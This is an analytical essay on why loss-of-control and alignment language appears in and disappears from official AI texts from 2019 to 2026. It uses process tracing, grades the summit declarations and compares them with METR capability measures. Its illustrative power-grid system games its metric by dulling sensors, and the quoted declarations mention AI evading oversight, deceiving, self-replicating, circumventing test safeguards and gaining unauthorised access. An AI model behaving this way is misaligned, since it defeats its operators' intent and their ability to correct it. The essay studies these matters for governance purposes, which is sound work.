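# Why loss of control entered official AI texts after 2022, and what this shows about its earlier omission

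## What the early frameworks left out, and how a later change can test the reasons

A trustworthy AI framework is an official list of properties that an AI system should have, such as fairness, transparency, robustness and human oversight. Governments and international bodies wrote many of these lists in 2018 and 2019. The best-known lists leave out goal alignment, which means that the goals an AI system actually pursues match what the people responsible for it intend.

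Loss of control entered official texts a few years later. In November 2023, governments at an AI safety summit in Britain signed the Bletchley Declaration, which listed problems of control and alignment among the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the time). The wording was absent from the summit declarations of 2025 and early 2026, then returned in autumn 2026. People have explained the earlier omission in several ways, and we can check their explanations against these later changes.

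### Two lists from 2019

The European list came from the High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), which the European Commission set up in June 2018. Its 52 members included computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers, company representatives, trade unionists and consumer advocates. They had nine months to write ethics guidelines, a schedule that many people attacked, some of the members among them, according to the group's coordinator, Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The group published on 8 April 2019. Trustworthy AI, in its definition, is lawful, ethical and robust, and the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) spell this out in seven requirements:

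- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and someone oversees the system. The overseer may step into single decisions ("human-in-the-loop"), monitor the system as it runs ("human-on-the-loop") or decide when to use it at all ("human-in-command").
- Technical robustness and safety: the system withstands attack, has a fallback plan, and is accurate, reliable and reproducible.
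- Privacy and data governance: the data are of good quality, and only people with a legitimate reason have access to them.
- Transparency: people can trace and explain the system's decisions, and know when they are dealing with a machine.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone, whatever their disabilities.
- Societal and environmental well-being: it benefits people, including future generations, and is sustainable.
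- Accountability: auditors can examine the algorithms, data and design, and people whom the system harms can get redress.

The guidelines were not binding, but they mattered because the European Commission later used their seven requirements as a guide for its AI legislation.

Six weeks after the European group published, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. All 36 members signed, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania (OECD, 2019). Its five principles are that AI should bring growth that everyone shares in; that the people who build and run it should respect human rights and treat others fairly; that they should be open about how it reaches its results; that the systems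 should be robust, secure and safe; and that someone should answer for how they work. Under the safety principle, systems should "function appropriately" and pose no unreasonable safety risk in normal use, in foreseeable use or misuse, and in other adverse conditions. The text covers human oversight in half a sentence, which gives "capacity for human determination" as one example of a safeguard.

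The most telling words are in the definitions. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". This assumes that the system's objectives are the ones humans set, which is what an inspector of goal alignment would want to find out. One could read the phrase more kindly, as meaning only the target that programmers write down, which nearly every machine-learning system has. But a trained system can end up pursuing something other than that target, and the target itself can be a poor statement of what the programmers wanted. The definition used the single word "objectives" for the written target, what the system pursues and what the programmers wanted. The OECD has since changed the wording to "explicit or implicit objectives", and in 2024 it added a provision on overriding systems that misbehave.

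### A supervised system with the wrong goal

Suppose an electricity company trains an AI system to schedule repairs on its power lines. The company wants the lines kept in good condition, but in training it scores the system on how few fault reports stay open. During testing, the reports come from a fixed archive, so the system can close one only by sending a crew, and it does this very well. Once in service, the system also has permission to calibrate the sensors that generate the reports. It starts making the sensors less sensitive, a little at a time, so that fewer reports arrive.

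The system could pass every check on the European list while its goal remains "few open reports" instead of the "sound lines" the company wanted. An engineer approves every repair order, so there is a human in the loop, and each order the engineer sees is sensible. The test results are accurate and reproducible. If the software crashes, the company has a fallback plan, which is to return to a manual schedule. The logs record every change of calibration, and the stated reason for each repair is true. No group of customers fares worse than another, and a named manager is accountable for the system.

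The frameworks' safety requirement does cover the outcome in this case, since a network with numb sensors is unsafe, and a good auditor reading the logs might well catch the problem before a line came down. But neither list requires the auditor to ask what the system is trying to achieve. Ordinary testing won't reveal this, because the two goals lead to the same behaviour under test conditions. The engineer's approval doesn't help much either, because it covers repair orders and the problem is in the calibration.

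The power company's problem is misalignment, a mismatch between the goals a system pursues and those people intended. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The company still has control, because once the engineer notices the problem, resetting the sensors takes an afternoon. Loss of control can also occur without misalignment, for example if a system does exactly what its owners want but runs so much of a country's payments that nobody dares to switch it off. The combination is worse than either alone, because a capable system with an unintended goal may achieve more of that goal if people can't interfere.

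Both lists include human oversight in some form, and it is the closest they come to a safeguard against loss of control. It requires the people who build and run a system to provide a supervisor and a way to intervene. Neither list has an entry on whether the system itself would interfere with the supervisor's ability to intervene.

### Four explanations of the omission

The capability explanation is that official texts left out loss of control while AI was weak and included it when language models became strong. A program that sorts X-rays gives people little reason to worry about its goals. Smuha reports that members of the AI HLEG argued until the last hour of their last meeting over whether artificial general intelligence, a machine able to learn any intellectual task that a person can, counted as a risk, though they widely accepted that long-term risks deserved assessment. This is roughly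 what one would expect from a committee discussing a technology that did not exist yet. On this account, ChatGPT and its successors ended the dispute by making the risk easier to believe in.

On the expert-group explanation, the wording depends on who sits in the groups that draft or advise. The AI HLEG adopted its text by consensus, and under such a rule a subject that a firm minority finds fanciful is unlikely to become one of the requirements, though it might with different members. According to Smuha, however, members often did not divide by stakeholder group on the most disputed points, including general AI. Testing this explanation therefore requires knowing what individual members believed, not just how many seats industry and civil society held.

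According to the advocacy explanation, loss of control entered the texts because campaigners, researchers or companies pressed for it, and it was left out in 2019 because too few of them did so or they pressed too gently. Some were active even then. The European draft drew more than 500 comments in a six-week consultation, and the commenters disagreed about general AI much as the members did. The explanation can be tested only if its defender says beforehand how much pressure would have been enough, because otherwise "too little pressure" can fit any result.

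The government-interest explanation is that a text's wording depends on what the host and the negotiating governments want from it. The OECD's governments stated part of what they wanted in the preamble to their Recommendation, which mentions preserving economic incentives to innovate and "turning AI trustworthiness into a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". Governments that want people to adopt AI have little to gain from a sentence about losing control of it, while those that want to lead the world on AI safety may gain a good deal. The European omission is harder to explain this way, because independent experts wrote that text and no government negotiated it, although officials from the member states commented on the draft in January 2019.

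### Supplying the missing condition

Nobody can rerun 2019 with stronger models or a different committee, but later changes can help test why the early frameworks left out loss of control. Each explanation attributes the omission to a condition that was missing in 2019 and later appeared in some places but not others. If the missing condition caused the omission, official texts should start to mention loss of control once the condition is present. If the texts stay the same, that counts against the explanation, at least as a complete account. Cases where the condition is later removed are also informative.

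The plant also shows where the reasoning can fail. If a plant lacks both water and light, water alone won't make it flower, but that doesn't mean drought did it no harm. Weak models and sceptical experts may likewise both have kept loss of control out of official texts in 2019. If so, stronger models would change nothing until the experts changed their minds too. The reason for a later inclusion also need not be the reverse of the reason for the earlier omission. Social scientists use the term equifinality for the possibility that several paths lead to the same outcome. *Process Tracing* (Bennett and Checkel, 2012) includes taking equifinality seriously in its standard for good work.

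The documents also differ in kind, since the 2019 frameworks list properties that systems should have, while a summit declaration states governments' views on risks and their plans. Diplomats can write "loss of control" into a declaration without anybody adding goal alignment to a list of requirements. When a body revises its own earlier framework, the change is therefore better evidence about the omission than a new declaration by other people.

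### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Process tracing is a political science method for finding the causes of a single case from evidence within it, such as who knew what, the order of events, and what participants said in private. It suits this question because there are too few texts for statistics. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted its tests by whether the prediction being tested is certain and whether it is unique, as Bennett and Checkel explain. A prediction is certain if the explanation can't be true without it. It is unique if no rival explanation would lead us to expect the same thing.

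A hoop test uses a prediction that is certain but not unique. Van Evera's example is whether the accused was in the state on the day of the murder. Anyone who wasn't there is innocent, but being there shows very little, since millions of others were there too. A smoking-gun test uses a prediction that is unique but not certain. A suspect holding a smoking gun just after the shot is strongly implicated, but a suspect without one may still be guilty. Tests whose predictions are both certain and unique are "doubly decisive" and rare. When a prediction is neither, the test is a "straw in the wind", which is weak individually but can add up with others.

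How much a test result shows depends on how hard the test was to pass. Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, illustrates this with the claim that women have high status in the Indian state of Kerala. If the claim is true, women there should do well on literacy and survival. They do, and this is meaningful evidence because poor regions rarely do well on those measures. A hoop test, which an explanation must pass to remain viable, is trivial when the condition it checks for is nearly always present. Checking whether language models were stronger in 2023 than in 2019 is a trivial hoop test for the capability explanation, because many other things also grew between those years.

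Timing is the simplest hoop test, since a cause has to come before its effect, as the BetterEvaluation guide points out. An open letter that appeared after the drafters had settled their wording did not produce that wording. A smoking gun would be something like a negotiator's note recording which delegation struck out a phrase and why. Such notes seldom become public, so their absence shows little. Bennett and Checkel note that missing evidence counts for less when people have reasons to hide it, and they advise discounting testimony from anyone with something to gain. That includes a minister who credits the summit's success to their own foresight and a campaigner who credits it to the campaign.

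Bennett and Checkel also recommend setting out what a range of explanations predicts before weighing the evidence for any of them, so that researchers don't favour one from the start.

| Explanation | When the language appears | In which bodies | In what words | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | After clear jumps in what models can do; it stays while models improve | Most bodies that deal with advanced AI, whoever their members are | Tied to what models can do, such as acting without supervision | The language disappears while models get stronger |
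| Expert-group | After new members or advisers arrive | Only those with new people | Close to what the new people had already written | The wording changes and the people don't, or the reverse |
| Advocacy | Soon after pressure builds; it weakens when pressure does | Those that the advocates approached | Phrases from letters, petitions and submissions | The wording precedes the pressure, or strong pressure achieves nothing |
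| Government-interest | When the host changes, or a leading government changes policy | Texts that governments negotiate, more than independent experts' reports | Whatever suits the host, and vague where signatories disagree | The wording survives changes of host and policy, or governments accept it against their plain interest |

The prediction in the capability row is the riskiest. Models did not get weaker in 2025, so if the language disappeared that year, the claim that capability alone decides the wording fails the hoop test. Its defenders can still claim that strong models are necessary for the language but not sufficient. That may well be true, but it needs its own evidence and leaves open what else was required.

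The government-interest explanation has a different weakness. It appeals mainly because it explains why the language disappeared in 2025, but evidence that suggested an explanation can't also independently test it. Bennett and Checkel allow new evidence from the same case if it is independent of the evidence that gave rise to the hypothesis. The language's return in autumn 2026 might qualify, as might records of what particular governments asked for.

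In a 2019 addendum to *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011), Collier endorses the political scientist Sherry Zaks's argument that rival explanations need not exclude one another. The four explanations here could easily form a chain: stronger models alarm researchers, the researchers write open letters, and a government reads the letters and appoints some of the signatories as advisers. All four would then be partly right, and the remaining question would be which link, if removed, would have kept the loss-of-control language out of official texts.

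### Why 2023 alone cannot decide

In the year before the Bletchley Declaration, OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4. Prominent researchers and heads of AI companies signed public warnings. The British government brought in new advisers on frontier AI and decided to host a summit on it. Every condition that had been missing earlier was now present, and because they all appeared within about twelve months, the timing alone doesn't show which of them brought loss of control into the declaration.

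So all four explanations fit the timing in 2023, at least when events are dated by month. More exact dates may show that one condition set off another, but better evidence comes from cases where some conditions held and others did not. Bodies that knew about the same models in 2023 had different members and answered to different governments, and some of them did not change their texts. From 2025, the models kept improving while the hosts of the summits changed.

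## What the summit declarations say about control, 2023 to 2026

Between November 2023 and November 2026, governments issued seven joint texts that the four explanations have to account for. Five came from a series of AI summits in Britain, South Korea (which produced two), France and India. Smaller groups of leaders issued the other two outside that series in autumn 2026.

A rough scale makes the texts easier to compare:

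- 0: nothing about people's control of AI.
- 1: human oversight appears as a general duty of those who build or run AI systems.
- 2: loss of control or misalignment appears as a risk.
- 3: the text describes how a system behaves, or might behave, when it escapes control, for example by evading oversight.

Each text gets the highest grade that any of its passages earns. The scale exists only for this comparison, and another reader could reasonably grade one or two of the texts one step higher or lower. The grades don't reflect how often a text uses the word "safety" or whether it requires anyone to act. The two 2019 frameworks, which include provisions on human oversight, would each get a 1.

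### Bletchley: a new paragraph next to the old list

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States, China, India and Brazil. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

In one sentence of the third paragraph, the governments list concerns that were already familiar in 2019: fairness and bias, privacy, safety, transparency, accountability, ethics, regulation, human rights and "appropriate human oversight". Six of the seven European requirements have a recognisable counterpart in that sentence, and the seventh, societal and environmental well-being, appears in the opening paragraphs.

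In the fourth paragraph, on frontier AI, the governments warn of substantial risks from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They say these risks arise partly because people poorly understand what the models can do, and that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic". In the seventh paragraph, they ask developers to be open about their plans for preventing "misuse and issues of control".

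The Bletchley Declaration places its new language beside the old list of properties, without replacing any of them or adding goal alignment to the list. The older properties apply to AI in general, including systems already used in housing, employment and justice, while control comes up only as a problem of the most capable models and a few dangerous specialised ones. A power company's repair scheduler would still fall under the old list alone. An official who thought the 2019 lists were complete for ordinary AI could have signed the declaration without changing their mind, so the declaration is weak evidence that governments had come to see a gap in those lists.

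The phrase "issues of control relating to alignment" is also ambiguous. It could mean that people can't stop a system whose goals differ from theirs, or merely that a model is bad at following instructions. Vague wording is easier for 28 countries to accept, but it may also just reflect the state of the subject. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), who directs a research programme on AI futures, remarked that key aspects of AI alignment "remain under-defined". Ó hÉigeartaigh also welcomed the inclusion of older concerns in the text and warned that attention to frontier risks must not detract from them.

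The grade is 2. The governments name the risk, but they don't describe anything a system would do.

### Seoul: two texts, one day apart

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the next summit, in May 2024. On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted a declaration, which the UK government published as the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The ten were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They wanted AI to be "safe, secure, and trustworthy", supported the new AI safety institutes, and noted companies' safety commitments. But the declaration contains nothing on control, misalignment or even human oversight. Its annex, the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024),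 is entirely about safety research but contains nothing on these subjects either, so the grade is 0.

The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union went further than anyone had at Bletchley. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists "meaningful human oversight" among its principles, which alone would score a 1. Three paragraphs later, right after a passage on chemical and biological weapons, the ministers recognise that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". Their examples are getting round safeguards, manipulation and deception, and "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which a system copies and changes itself without human permission. In the same paragraph, they acknowledge the need to prevent "misuse or misalignment" of highly capable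 AI agents.

This passage covers a system that works against its supervisor, which both 2019 frameworks had left out. It also uses the word "propensity", which refers to what a system tends to do rather than what it can do, and is therefore much closer to the question of its goals. The UK government's press summary of the statement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, has AI's "ability to evade human oversight" instead, which leaves out the tendency.

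The grade is 3 even though the ministers hedged, writing that such risks "could" arise and that researchers should gather more data on them.

The ministers' list leaves out China, Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, and adds Mexico and New Zealand. It includes all ten countries behind the leaders' declaration, so the same governments endorsed a text that scored 0 on Tuesday and one that scored 3 on Wednesday. They are very unlikely to have changed their minds overnight. The most likely reason is that leaders sign something short and general and ministers fill in the detail. Whatever the reason, a text that leaves out loss of control doesn't show that its signatories thought the risk unreal.

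### Paris and New Delhi: the language disappears

The third summit met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The signatories listed with the final statement are 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The list includes China but not the United States or Britain.

The Paris statement gets a grade of 0, although "safe" and "safety" still occur in it several times. The signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", and they wrote that its benefits depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They also praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety. But they did not repeat what those summits had said about control or mention human oversight. The word "risks" occurs once, in a promise to keep addressing the risks of AI "to information integrity". At Seoul, the ministers had hoped to develop proposals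 on thresholds for severe risk in time for Paris, but the Paris statement doesn't mention thresholds.

A change of agenda partly explains this. According to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an internal note from the week before the summit, France had planned a broader meeting than the previous two. Its five topics were AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The wider agenda left less room for each subject, but the statement included an observatory on AI's energy use and could also have included a sentence on control.

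The declaration from India's summit a year later left out more. The AI Impact Summit (2026) met in New Delhi on 18 and 19 February, and Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the declaration came out on 21 February with the United States and China among its backers. The declaration had 88 endorsers that day, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 countries and international organisations by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

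The New Delhi text does not contain the words "safety", "safe", "risk", "control" or "oversight". "Voluntary" occurs ten times. The passage closest to these topics comes under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", where the signatories call for AI that is secure, trustworthy and robust and recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

One sentence in that passage resembles one in the Bletchley Declaration. In 2023 the governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In 2026 they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", which replaces "risks" with "security aspects" and drops the urgency. The resemblance could be a coincidence, since "deepening our understanding" is a common phrase in diplomatic texts, but if the Indian drafters did work from the older sentence, someone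 deliberately removed the word "risks".

The grade is again 0. Both this text and the Paris statement therefore rank below the frameworks of 2019.

### Autumn 2026: the language returns, with fewer signatures

On 21 September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests, a group of leaders issued a one-page statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. Other leaders could add their names, and Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries a day later in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States, China, Britain, France, India and Japan were not among the first signatories.

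This time the statement's title mentions control. The third paragraph reports that capable systems have been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". The ministers at Seoul had described evasion only as a possibility. The leaders also write that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They don't use the words "alignment" or "misalignment", or say why the systems behaved as they did. The statement still gets a grade of 3, because the grade depends only on whether a text describes the behaviour.

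Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The Élysée calls the resulting text the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Government of the Netherlands calls it the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The lists of signatories also differ, because the text stayed open for signature. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It has nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but not Sakana AI, which is on the Canadian list. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s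 Paris Call* that the United States took part through its Treasury Secretary but didn't sign, and that China, Google and Meta didn't sign either.

The Canadian and Dutch versions have the same passage on control. It appears in the first of three commitments, on a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The framework is to cover "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Of the seven texts, only this one contains the exact phrase "loss of control". In the second commitment, developers promise "fail-safe mechanisms" for shutting down the models they control, including models still in training or used only by the company's own staff. The third covers the reporting of "AI control incidents".

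The grade is 2, though there is a case for 3 because "growing autonomy" is arguably a kind of behaviour. The text also mentions circumventing safeguards, but its example is "abliteration", in which people, not the system, get around the safeguards by editing a model so that it stops refusing requests.

On paper, the Paris Declaration demands more than the Call for Control does. Its promise of a shutdown mechanism comes closer than anything else in the seven texts to making control a required property of a system, as the 2019 lists did with transparency. But it leaves out goal alignment, so an inspector could confirm that the off switch works without learning anything about what the system is trying to achieve.

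### The texts side by side

| Text | Date | Signatories | Words on control or alignment | Position | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; both the US and China | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Fourth paragraph, right after the older properties; "issues of control" again in the seventh | 2 |
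| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU; the US but not China | None | – | 0 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU; the US but not China | "capability or propensity to evade human oversight"; "misuse or misalignment" | Paragraph 1.4, after the passage on weapons | 3 |
| Paris AI Action Summit statement | 10–11 February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; China but not the US | None | – | 0 |
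| New Delhi Declaration | 18–19 February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations by 24 February; both the US and China | None | – | 0 |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | At first 20 countries and the European Commission; neither the US nor China | "circumventing testing safeguards"; "human direction, oversight and control" | Title, third paragraph and sixth paragraph | 3 |
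| Paris Declaration on AI safety and security | 9 November 2026 | 9 countries and 9 companies on the Dutch list; neither the US nor China | "model misalignment, including loss of control"; "AI control incidents" | First and third commitments | 2 |

A change in signatories does not explain why the language disappeared from the New Delhi declaration, because 26 of the 28 original Bletchley countries endorsed it, all except Nigeria and Türkiye. Such a change could have mattered more in Paris in 2025, where 22 of the 28 endorsed the declaration and the six missing countries included the United States and Britain.

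The grades also do not simply fall as the number of signatories rises. The two largest groups produced texts with nothing on control, but so did the eleven signatories of the Seoul Declaration, and the ministers' text, with 28 signatories, received a 3.

The return in 2026 is narrower than the grades suggest. The Bletchley Declaration is still the only one of these texts that both names the problem of control and has the signatures of the United States and China. The process also differed. A summit host wants as many guests as possible to sign, so a phrase that a few of them dislike may be cut. The Call for Control was open to any leader who agreed with it, and those who didn't could stay away without consequence. Some of the difference between February and September 2026 must come from this. A like-for-like test would need another summit in the original series, with the usual attendees.

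### What signing a non-binding text shows

None of the seven texts is a treaty. The Council of the European Union's note classes the 2025 Paris statement as a "non-binding instrument", and the New Delhi signatories described even their own guidelines and principles as voluntary and non-binding. Unlike a treaty, which may require a government to change its laws, a summit declaration creates no legal duties, so a government can sign a sentence that it doubts or hasn't thought about much. Stanciuc reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained almost at once that the November 2026 declaration had no means of enforcement.

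Signatures on these texts are poor evidence of what governments believe. Australia, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain and the United Arab Emirates signed the Bletchley Declaration, the 2025 Paris statement, the New Delhi Declaration and the Call for Control. It is far simpler to suppose that they signed each text because they found it acceptable than that all nine worried about control in 2023, stopped worrying by 2025, and started again in September 2026. Some views may have changed, since some of these governments changed leaders in those years and the incidents of 2026 surely alarmed people.

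The Council's note on the 2025 statement suggests that governments take the wording of these declarations seriously. EU member states authorised the European Commission to negotiate in December 2024. Their delegations discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and could send written comments, and the final version reflected their feedback. Governments know that a phrase in one declaration tends to reappear in the next, and that campaigners will quote it at them.

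A phrase in a declaration shows that every signatory was willing to be seen agreeing to it. A phrase may be missing because one powerful delegation objected, the host never proposed it, or the drafters left it for another document, as probably happened at Seoul. Since the declarations are not legally binding, governments had no need to leave out loss of control to avoid a legal obligation. That makes it slightly more likely that they disliked the message, feared what it might lead to, or didn't care enough to insist on including it.

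The final texts can't show which of these it was, but the written comments that delegations sent in January 2025 might. A comment asking to add or remove a sentence on control would be nearly conclusive.

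## The case that more capable language models caused the change

The simplest explanation for the new wording is that AI got better. In 2019 the most talked-about language model was OpenAI's GPT-2, which could write a few plausible paragraphs before becoming incoherent. At that time, fears of AI escaping human control were about machines that nobody had built.

Researchers gave the drafters of the 2019 frameworks little reason to hurry. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers who had answered similar questions in 2016. Their combined forecast for a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outdo people at every task, had moved from 2062 to 2076. British politicians were also in no hurry. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, quotes a House of Lords committee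 that considered superintelligent machines in 2018 and found AI's real risks "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users. The AI systems that politicians had heard of before then mostly did one job, such as playing Go or recommending videos. ChatGPT could draft a minister's speech, explain a tax rule and write computer code. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was better at all of this. Rishi Sunak, who had become Britain's prime minister a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023.

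The Bletchley Declaration fits this account well. It defines frontier AI as models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of the day, and it attributes problems of control partly to capabilities that "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". Ritchie and colleagues report that, in a speech shortly before the summit, Sunak asked how the government could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". People didn't fully understand neural networks in 2019 either, but poor understanding matters much more when a system can do many things.

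### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the research behind modern AI, and they shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun. In spring 2023 Hinton left Google to speak freely about the risks of AI, and expressed some regret about his life's work. He told *The New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He gave two main reasons in interviews that spring. First, models like GPT-4 had far more knowledge than any one person, despite having far fewer connections than a human brain. Second, many copies of a model can each learn something different and share it with all the others at once, which people can't do.

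Bengio, who later chaired an international scientific report on AI safety, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that human-level AI had seemed decades or even centuries away. He now thought it could arrive within a few years or a couple of decades, and he said nobody yet knew how to make such a system reliably do what people intend.

Both men changed their minds mainly about timing. They had already heard the argument that a very clever machine might not do as it was told, but the models convinced them that it might soon apply to real machines, as the capability explanation requires. Hinton's testimony is also more credible than most, because he was disowning part of his life's work. But LeCun, who shared the prize with them and was then at Meta, saw the same models and still dismissed such fears.

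### What the surveys found

The research group AI Impacts put similar questions to a much larger group of researchers. In summer 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released, it surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. It repeated the survey in autumn 2023, inviting authors from six conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the second survey drew 2,778 replies, from 15% of those contacted.

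The main question was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each respondent's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2060 in the 2022 survey and in 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date had moved by only one year in the six years before the 2022 survey.

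The exact dates are not very reliable. When the team asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the forecast in the 2023 survey was 2116. For 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average. Still, most of the forecasts moved earlier, as we would expect if more capable models caused the change.

Some of the 2023 forecasts already look far too slow. The respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of those, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that an AI company could probably replace all its human researchers with AI in 2027, unless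 somebody deliberately slows progress. These six forecasters follow the subject closely but are not a cross-section of the field.

One answer did not change. AI Impacts also asked how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10% in 2022 and 10% again in 2023. The question set no deadline, so the same 10% may have felt a good deal closer the second time. But it is awkward for anyone who thinks that researchers ignored loss of control until chatbots opened their eyes. Before ChatGPT existed, the typical respondent already gave it a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. (Only 162 people answered that question in 2022, so the figure is rough.)

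AI Impacts published the 2023 results two months after the Bletchley summit, so they can't have influenced the declaration. They are evidence only of what researchers thought at the time.

### Measuring capability from 2019 to 2026

METR's time horizon is the best available measure of AI ability that covers the whole period and can be compared with the wording of official texts. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

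METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. A model with that horizon also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

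METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of up to 27 hours for the best public models.

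The table lists these horizons beside the official texts, which are graded from 0 (nothing about human control of AI) to 3 (a description of a system escaping control).

| Date | Leading public model | Time horizon | Official texts from about that time | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 2 seconds | European guidelines; OECD Recommendation | 1; 1 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes | – | – |
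| November 2023 | GPT-4, updated version | 4 minutes | Bletchley Declaration | 2 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 6 minutes | Seoul Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement | 0; 3 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | Paris summit statement | 0 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | New Delhi Declaration | 0 |
| November 2026 | Best public models | Up to 27 hours | Paris Declaration | 2 |

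The latest figures are the least certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it properly. The 27-hour figure comes from a new and harder set of tasks, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in that set are estimates. It adds that the models still lag behind people on work that needs judgment. But even an error by a factor of five would be small compared with the rise from two seconds to more than a day.

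The time horizon grew about 120-fold between the 2019 frameworks and the Bletchley summit, and the grade rose from 1 to 2. The time horizon then grew about 180-fold between Bletchley and New Delhi, but the grade fell to 0.

### Able models, but little sign of resistance

A time horizon measures a model's ability but not its obedience, so a model with a horizon of a month could still do exactly what it was told. When the governments at Bletchley warned about loss of control in 2023, there was plenty of evidence that models were capable but very little that they would resist control.

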